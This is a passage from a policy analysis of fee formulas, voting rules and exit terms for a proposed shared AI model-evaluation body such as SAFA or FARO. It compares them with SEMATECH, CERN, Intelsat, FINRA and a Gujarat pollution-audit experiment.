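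The members' behavior may be better evidence. In July 1994, SEMATECH's board voted to continue without federal money. The last grant came in fiscal 1996, and members then paid more than they had while the government was matching their dues. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, had earlier estimated that better production saved it $200 million to $300 million. But companies with little use for the research had already left, so the remaining members' willingness to pay does not show that every founder got its money's worth.

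### Benefits to outsiders

It is unclear how much non-members gained from SEMATECH. The ten non-members GAO interviewed generally reported slight benefits at most, although five thought SEMATECH was doing at least a moderate amount for the industry's competitiveness. A study that Flamm and Wang describe found some evidence that non-members' share prices rose after SEMATECH announced technical results. SEMATECH called the benefits to non-members "considerable" in its final report to the Defense Department, but it had an interest in persuading its public funder that the money had helped the whole country.

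SEMATECH's priorities changed when the subsidy ended. Its earlier mission statements were about the US industry as a whole, but in February 1996 its board adopted one about creating "shared competitive advantage" for members. According to the final report, a privately funded body had to put its members first. An evaluation pool could face the same pressure. If the government or a charity pays half the cost, members have less reason to object when outsiders use the tests for free. If that money stops, members will probably want to keep more of the tests to themselves.

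### Which firms join patent pools?

Companies in a patent pool license their patents together and divide the royalties. They have to agree on shares of income rather than cost, but they face the same choice about whether to join. Layne-Farrar and Lerner's *To Join or Not to Join* (2008) pointed out that theories of patent pools had almost always assumed every eligible company joins, although modern pools are voluntary.

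Companies' decisions about joining patent pools are usually hard to study because nobody knows which companies could have joined. Layne-Farrar and Lerner's *To join or not to join* (2011) avoids this problem by looking at pools for technical standards. Companies that help set a standard identify the patents it needs, so the researchers could find eligible patents that their owners had kept out of the pools.

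Companies that both owned patents and made products were more likely to join than those that made no such products, which makes sense because manufacturers gain from easy access to other members' patents as well as from royalties. Members whose patents were of similar value seemed more likely to accept a rule that divides royalties according to how many patents each member had.

Suppose two companies each own ten patents that a standard needs, and their pool divides $10 million a year by patent count. Each company gets $5 million, and if both sets are equally valuable, neither has much reason to object. If one set is responsible for $8 million of the income, its owner loses $3 million a year and may prefer to license alone. Equal fees for an evaluation pool would have the same weakness if one member supplied most of the useful tests.

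These results show which companies join pools with which rules, but they don't prove that changing a rule would change who joins. A pool's founders choose the rule, and they may count patents because they already expect members with similar portfolios.

### CERN charges by income and Intelsat charged by use

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, bases each member country's contribution on its national income. Its 1953 convention limits how much of the budget any one country must pay and gives each country one vote, whatever its contribution. Countries that join late also pay a special contribution towards earlier building costs, like the late-entry fee discussed above. A country that gives notice that it is leaving remains a member until the end of the following financial year.

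Spain joined CERN in 1961, left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. The usual explanation for its departure is cost. Spain had few particle physicists at the time, so it got less for a fee based on national income than France or West Germany did. A charge based on use might have kept Spain in, but it would have shifted costs to countries with more physicists.

Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, linked payment to use. Under agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's ownership share was based on its share of the traffic, and it had to invest in the same proportion. A member whose traffic grew faster than the others' had to buy a larger stake. Votes on the board depended on ownership, but no member could cast more than 40% of them. A member could leave on three months' notice but still owed its share of commitments the consortium had already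 made.

Like LUMI's access rule, this one leaves little room for free-riding. Under the rule, the US representative's share of Intelsat, initially 61%, fell as other countries' traffic grew. A compute pool could copy the rule, with a similar limit on votes. But Intelsat also required members to consult it before using rival international satellites, to avoid causing it significant economic harm. AI developers would find it hard to defend such a restriction under competition law. Private satellite companies entered the market anyway in the 1980s, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001, with its members as shareholders.

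| Body | Fee base | Votes | Terms for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Not public; totals fit equal dues | One director per voting member | Three-year minimum; the rest is not public | Grew from four members to six |
| Partnership on AI | Not public | Board includes companies and nonprofits | Not public | Baidu left in 2020 |
| SEMATECH | 1% of chip sales, from $1 million to $15 million | Member-led board, with one seat for suppliers | Two years' notice | Three of 14 left by 1993; others paid on without a subsidy |
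| CERN | National income, with a limit | One per country | End of the year after notice | Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983 |
| Intelsat | Use | By ownership, up to 40% | Three months' notice, plus existing commitments | Became a company in 2001 |

### Testing the models against this record

SEMATECH kept 11 members for years, far more than the three that the simplest free-riding model allows. That model assumes that outsiders benefit as much as members. But SEMATECH's members got equipment earlier, talked to one another's engineers and avoided duplicate work, so the example with A, B and C describes SEMATECH better. An evaluation pool that mainly saves its members money could probably also keep more than three members.

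The comparison is less certain because the government paid for half the work during SEMATECH's most fragile years. Members did continue after the subsidy ended, but by then they had a working organization and trained staff. Nobody knows whether 14 rivals would have started SEMATECH if they had needed to pay the full cost themselves.

The cases also suggest that membership can become a worse deal even if the fee formula stays the same. SEMATECH changed what it did with the money, and Spain's fee reflected the size of its economy more than its use of the laboratory. Both cases fit the prediction that a member leaves when its bill exceeds what membership is worth to it. But this prediction is hard to prove wrong, since anyone can say afterwards that a member who left must have valued membership at less than its bill.

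We cannot tell from the record whether developers would settle on the Shapley value or the nucleolus. None of the five bodies in the table is known to use either method, and testing either one would require cost figures for every possible group of members. SEMATECH's dues, a percentage with a minimum and a maximum, are much easier to calculate. Those dues and the Tennessee Valley Authority's rounded shares suggest that negotiators prefer a simple rule as long as no important member leaves.

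Stated reasons for leaving are also unreliable. A company may cite cost because that offends nobody, or criticize the research in the hope of changing it, as Motorola did. The available cases are a biased sample too, because consortia whose founders never agreed on fees seldom leave records. For AI, the most useful missing facts are what each Forum member pays, whether any applicant has refused to join because of the terms, and what a member would owe if it left early.

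## What rules have been proposed for a shared AI evaluation body?

Most 2026 plans for AI borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that regulates its own members, usually under government supervision. Brokerage firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can overrule it. An AI version would need rules on fees, votes and penalties, and these would matter far more than they do at the Frontier Model Forum, which has a small budget.

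### From FARO to SAFA

Thomas proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. It would check developers' safety and security practices before they release frontier models in the United States. As a private body, it could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold the security clearances required for tests involving weapons. Google suggested that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department supervise it.

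Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed in July with a personal essay asking for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. He wanted it to be working by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC.

Developers had a particular reason to want rules that summer. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic disable a newly released model, Fable 5, and that the White House had then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. These episodes changed the disagreement point in the talks about a common body. Without an agreement, a developer could no longer count on avoiding government restrictions, which made predictable rules worth paying for.

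The White House plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

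The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei called in September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

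### Who would be inside SAFA?

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors, 李 reports. It would also work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group was considering well-known candidates to lead SAFA, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but had not yet approached all of them.

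The group had not decided who could join. It did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that this would let three companies write rules for competitors that had no part in drafting them. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem.

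The group also disagreed about whether SAFA should run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but several members thought it lacked the resources for the work ahead and wanted SAFA to add tests. This question affects the budget more than any other open one. A body that only writes standards and certifies auditors might need a few dozen staff, while one that tests every frontier model would cost closer to the $96 million in the example with A, B and C.

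Zuckerberg's opposition may have left Meta in a weaker position. The stalled plan would have put the companies under a public supervisor, to whom Meta could have brought objections. If SAFA succeeds on its own, Meta's closest rivals will write the first standards. Meta can still refuse to follow them, which would do it little harm unless customers or officials begin to expect SAFA's approval.

Meta did join a wider agreement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes a voluntary accord that was the subject of a White House meeting on September 29, in which Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia took part. Developers promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But each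 would arrange its own controls, so they did not have to agree on how to share costs.

SAFA's founders do not appear to have announced a charter, a fee schedule or a launch by early December. They have continued to sign general promises. LaCasse (2026) reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten principles for responsible development after two months of negotiation. Companies can sign principles like these without telling one another what they spend on testing or giving a rival a vote.

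### The main designs side by side

In an older plan, from 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a consortium that would have admitted outside evaluators as well as developers. It would have helped manage "responsible scaling" policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. The paper recommended consulting the people involved, holding workshops and writing a final proposal before seeking funding.

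Most of these designs exist only in outline, so the table has gaps.

| | FARO | Hassabis | Thomas | SAFA | 2023 consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Developers of frontier models, using 10²⁶ training operations as a first test | Rules also cover foreign models | US developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations | Undecided | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Fee base | Industry funding, with no formula | Industry funding | Levy on companies that supply computing power | – | To follow a final proposal |
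| Votes | Board of independent and industry directors | – | Members elect the industry governors | – | – |
| Independence | A federal agency can veto rules | Federal supervision | Independent majority and a federal supervisor | No government oversight | Evaluators belong alongside developers |
| Enforcement | Annual outside audits, and a statement before each release | – | Examinations, extra tests and fines, with appeals to a court | Not set out | Coordinated response to dangerous results |
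| Exit | – | – | Only by giving up frontier models | – | – |

Thomas complained in July that earlier proposals did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer disputed a finding. Under Thomas's plan, examiners would audit a model at every stage from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A developer that contested a finding would first try to settle the dispute with the staff. If that failed, it could appeal to the board, then to the government supervisor, and finally to a federal court. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model, and leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor.

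### How existing regulators divide their costs

FINRA charges its members fees based on revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume, among other things. The revenue fee has different rates for different bands of revenue. Before FINRA began raising its fees in 2022, a firm paid $1,200 on its first $1 million of revenue, then 0.1215% of revenue up to $25 million, 0.2599% of the next $25 million and much lower rates on most revenue above that. A firm with $50 million in revenue owed about $95,000, or 0.19%, while one with $1 billion owed about $450,000, or 0.045%. Like SEMATECH's cap on dues, these bands kept the largest members' bills well below what a flat percentage would have produced.

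Paying higher fees does not give a firm more votes at FINRA. Thomas notes that its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Under FINRA's by-laws, member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms choose three, mid-sized firms choose one, and large firms also choose three, though they pay far higher fees than small firms.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules to prevent blackouts, charges each utility that delivers power a share of its costs proportional to the electricity the utility's customers use. The utilities pass the charge on. A federal energy regulator approves the budget.

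The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, inspects the firms that audit companies' accounts. It gets most of its money from the audited companies, charging each according to its stock market value and exempting the smallest. An auditor may not sign a clean report for a company that has not paid its share. An AI body could similarly withhold its certificate until a developer paid, although this would have little effect if nobody asked to see the certificate.

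These bodies can use rough formulas because the companies cannot easily leave. Most brokerages that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, and a utility cannot choose another grid regulator. A voluntary AI body that charged members by revenue would face the problem described earlier, where A would pay $67.2 million for tests it could run alone for $60 million.

### What would a levy on computing raise?

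Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate for Thomas's levy, as a percentage of spending on computing. Companies that supply computing power could pass the levy on to their customers. A separate proposal, for an AI Assessment Fund, would charge 0.05% of AI capital expenditure (spending on data centers, chips and other long-lasting equipment).

Epoch AI puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion. If companies spend that much in a year, the Fund would raise about $500 million, roughly six times the $84 million that IFP estimated for a fully equipped CAISI. A levy of less than 0.01% of that spending would cover IFP's estimate. Thomas suggests budgeting about $1 million a year for each engineer. At that rate, half of the Fund's income would pay for 250 technical staff.

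A rate that sounds tiny can thus raise more money than a new testing body could sensibly spend. It can also raise much less a year later, because companies sharply cut their building plans in a slump. If capital expenditure fell by 60%, the Fund's income would drop from $500 million to $200 million, while developers would keep releasing models using their existing data centers. Spending on computer use should be steadier. The Fund could also save part of its income in good years.

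A levy would ease bargaining among developers because others would pay much of the bill. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. In the example with A, B and C, $26 million of the $96 million bill is for shared test design and running the joint body. Suppose a levy covers that $26 million, and A, B and C use 30%, 12% and 8% of the computing it applies to. If suppliers pass on the whole levy, the developers pay the following amounts, in millions of dollars.

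| Developer | Own model-specific work | Share of the levy | Total | Cost of testing alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 35 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 3.1 | 23.1 | 40 |
| C | 15 | 2.1 | 17.1 | 30 |

Other customers pay the remaining $13 million. No developer or pair could do better by leaving, even if leaving freed it from the levy. This resembles the government's subsidy to SEMATECH, except that the money comes from hospitals, banks and anyone else that rents AI chips. Customers that never use a frontier model can fairly object, although they too would suffer from an attack that better testing could have prevented.

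The levy also needs a careful definition of a supplier. Google trains models in its own data centers, and SpaceX uses some of its machines for its own products. A charge on computing sold to customers would not cover this use and would fall mainly on developers that rent computing. Congress would have to include computing that companies supply to themselves and estimate its price, since there is no sale to set one.

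### Does a threshold of 10²⁶ operations catch the right developers?

Google and Thomas both start with the number of mathematical operations used to train a model, because officials can apply that measure immediately. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has since given a strong reason to doubt the figure they chose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

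Anthropic might still qualify, because under Thomas's rule a developer belongs if it maintains even one model above the line, and "most" allows for one. But a company could leave the body by retiring its only model above the line, even if its newer ones were more dangerous. A startup that copied the efficient methods might never have to join. And if the body tested only models above the line, it could miss several of the most capable ones.

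A lower threshold would help for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, so even a threshold of 10²⁵ would stop covering it after about two years. Companies are also building more large models, and Epoch AI points out that a fixed threshold will cover a growing number of them unless it is raised. Raising it would exclude more of the models that reach the same ability with less computing, but leaving it in place would bring in many ordinary models.

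Anthropic's framework from June combines a lower compute threshold with a financial test. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if their developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. This would exempt most small companies, but also a startup that spent $600 million on research, earned little and built a model as capable as Anthropic's.

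Google wants a capability test to quickly replace the count of operations. The new test would measure whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. These abilities are closer to what the body cares about, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether its developer belongs. For C, the full set of model-specific tests costs $15 million. The body could instead screen new models with the quick comparison described at the start, and require full tests only for those that score near existing members' models. Developers could still understate a model's abilities by making little effort to bring them out, so the body would have to run or check the screening itself.

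Developers have also discussed measuring pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using it to set common limits on development. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a network, so loss alone is a poor test for membership.

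The government supervisor in Thomas's plan could designate individual companies as well as update the threshold. Kaplan's figures make the power to designate companies more important than it looked in July, but also more contentious, because a designated company could argue that officials had singled it out.

### Who would control a board with so few members?

FINRA's elections work partly because it has more than 3,000 member firms. An AI body might have five or six. Suppose five developers elect five industry governors, with one vote each for every seat. Three founders that vote together can fill all five seats. Reserving a seat for small developers, as FINRA does for small firms, would help, but if only one developer counted as small, the seat would belong to that company. Thomas prefers elections to a seat for each company because elected governors are less able to push rules that favor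 one firm, but this advantage shrinks when there are few voters.

Independent governors would have to provide most of the protection. Thomas wants them to outnumber industry governors by two or three. With eight independents and five industry governors, a united industry would need two independents' support to win a vote. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the selection method weakens it, because each new independent would need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the independents. If three founders controlled all five industry seats, they could reject any candidate they thought too critical. A law or a selection committee would choose the first independents, so the founders' influence would grow only as those governors' terms ended.

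Thomas defends the double approval on the grounds that developers need to respect the people who judge them. Their respect matters more in a voluntary body, because a developer that distrusts the board can leave. The case for an industry veto is weaker when membership is compulsory. The supervisor could then appoint someone if the two sides failed to agree within a few months.

The plan also gives no vote to some of the companies it affects. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not join, partly because foreign nationals cannot get the clearances needed for the most sensitive tests. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the body had certified it. For models that anyone can download, the supervisor would keep a register of approved versions and test them at public expense. The excluded developers resemble C in the earlier discussion of exclusion, because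 the members' standard affects what they can sell. Their main protection would be the supervisor's power to reject a rule.

Rivalry among members could help with enforcement. Thomas argues that each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one member will usually want the body to enforce it. That seems plausible when one company finds a rule easy to follow, but less so when all of them find it burdensome, as they might with a long delay before release.

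### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Under FARO, a developer could hire an independent auditor to check each year whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, and only FARO would receive the final version. Google says these rules would protect security and intellectual property. But an auditor that relies on repeat business has the conflict of interest noted earlier, and outsiders could not read the report to check for leniency.

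A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this conflict of interest can matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants that had to have their pollution audited. Under the normal system, each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. For about half of the plants, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

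- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the normal system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the rules. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat's pollution regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

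The experiment is good evidence against letting AI developers pick and pay their own auditors. The researchers introduced the changes together and could not fully separate their effects, so the experiment is weaker evidence for any one remedy.

Central payment should transfer most easily. A levy or common fund could pay evaluators a fixed rate without requiring anyone to reveal more about a model than before. Random assignment is harder because only a few organizations can test whether a model would help build a biological weapon, whereas Gujarat had many auditors that could measure smoke. If four evaluators have the skills and two already do other work for the developer, the draw is between the remaining two. The developer may also refuse to admit an evaluator whose security it has not examined. A pool could address this by clearing several teams in advance and drawing among them.

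Repeat tests are a less reliable check on honesty for AI models than for physical measurements. If two engineers measure the same chimney and get very different numbers, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. But the second team to test a model may get a worse result merely because it wrote better prompts. The body could limit this problem by having the second team rerun the first team's exact procedure on some tests and use its own methods on others.

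Checking a sample can still deter cheating. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 tests and falsifies three of them. Another team that reruns six of the 30 at random has about a 50% chance of including at least one falsified test. In the example with A, B and C, repeating a fifth of the $70 million of model-specific work would cost at most $14 million and raise the total bill by about 15%. A body could pay less by repeating only the tests whose results allowed a model's release.

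Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish polluters, which probably explains why the plants cleaned up once the reports became accurate. SAFA's power to act on a bad report is still undefined. Even honest audits might change little if a developer could receive a bad report in confidence and release the model anyway.

### Would compulsory testing work better?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a purely voluntary system, although the company is helping to plan SAFA. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation on November 30. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test every frontier model for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block both commercial releases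 and dangerous training inside companies, subject to a defined procedure. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would also work inside every frontier developer. Amodei's main argument against self-regulation is that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

An example with invented figures shows where this argument is strong. Suppose each of six developers has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a year if its models are not tested, and a 2% chance if they are. The chance of at least one accident is 47% if none are tested and 11% if all six are. If one developer stays out, the chance is 19%, so a voluntary body of five would achieve most of the reduction. But the developer that refuses may be the most careless. If its own risk is 40%, the chance of at least one accident is 46% even when the other five test everything.

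Compulsory membership also prevents free-riding and makes dividing the costs less delicate, since nobody can leave over a high fee. But C would lose the ability to refuse to pay more than its stand-alone cost of $30 million. If the law requires C to belong in order to sell its models, the body could charge it $60 million or $100 million before C gave up a profitable business. A supervisor would therefore have to limit fees by approving them and hearing complaints.

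Direct government testing avoids giving rivals control over one another, but it depends on public budgets and pay scales. Thomas accepts that Congress could let an agency charge the industry and pay high salaries, but argues that in practice it does not let civil servants earn $1 million, and that it creates self-regulatory organizations (SROs) when it wants experts who can move quickly. A president can also now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board with fixed terms may be better protected from political pressure than a government tester.

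The two approaches can be combined, with the government assigning Amodei's licensed organizations at random to do the testing and a levy paying for it. This would keep most of the protections from the Gujarat experiment without requiring the government to hire every specialist. SAFA could still do useful work, such as drafting methods and certifying auditors, though its founders would have less control than under their own plan.

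A law may take some time. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

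Until then, the government could make joining a voluntary body more attractive. Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy AI only from developers that follow CAISI-approved standards. In the earlier example of a shared testing facility, a developer gained $20 million more by staying out of a full pool than by joining it. A federal contract worth more than $20 million in profit would be enough to change that decision, but it wouldn't persuade a developer that sells only to consumers or one that expects to lose the contract to a rival.
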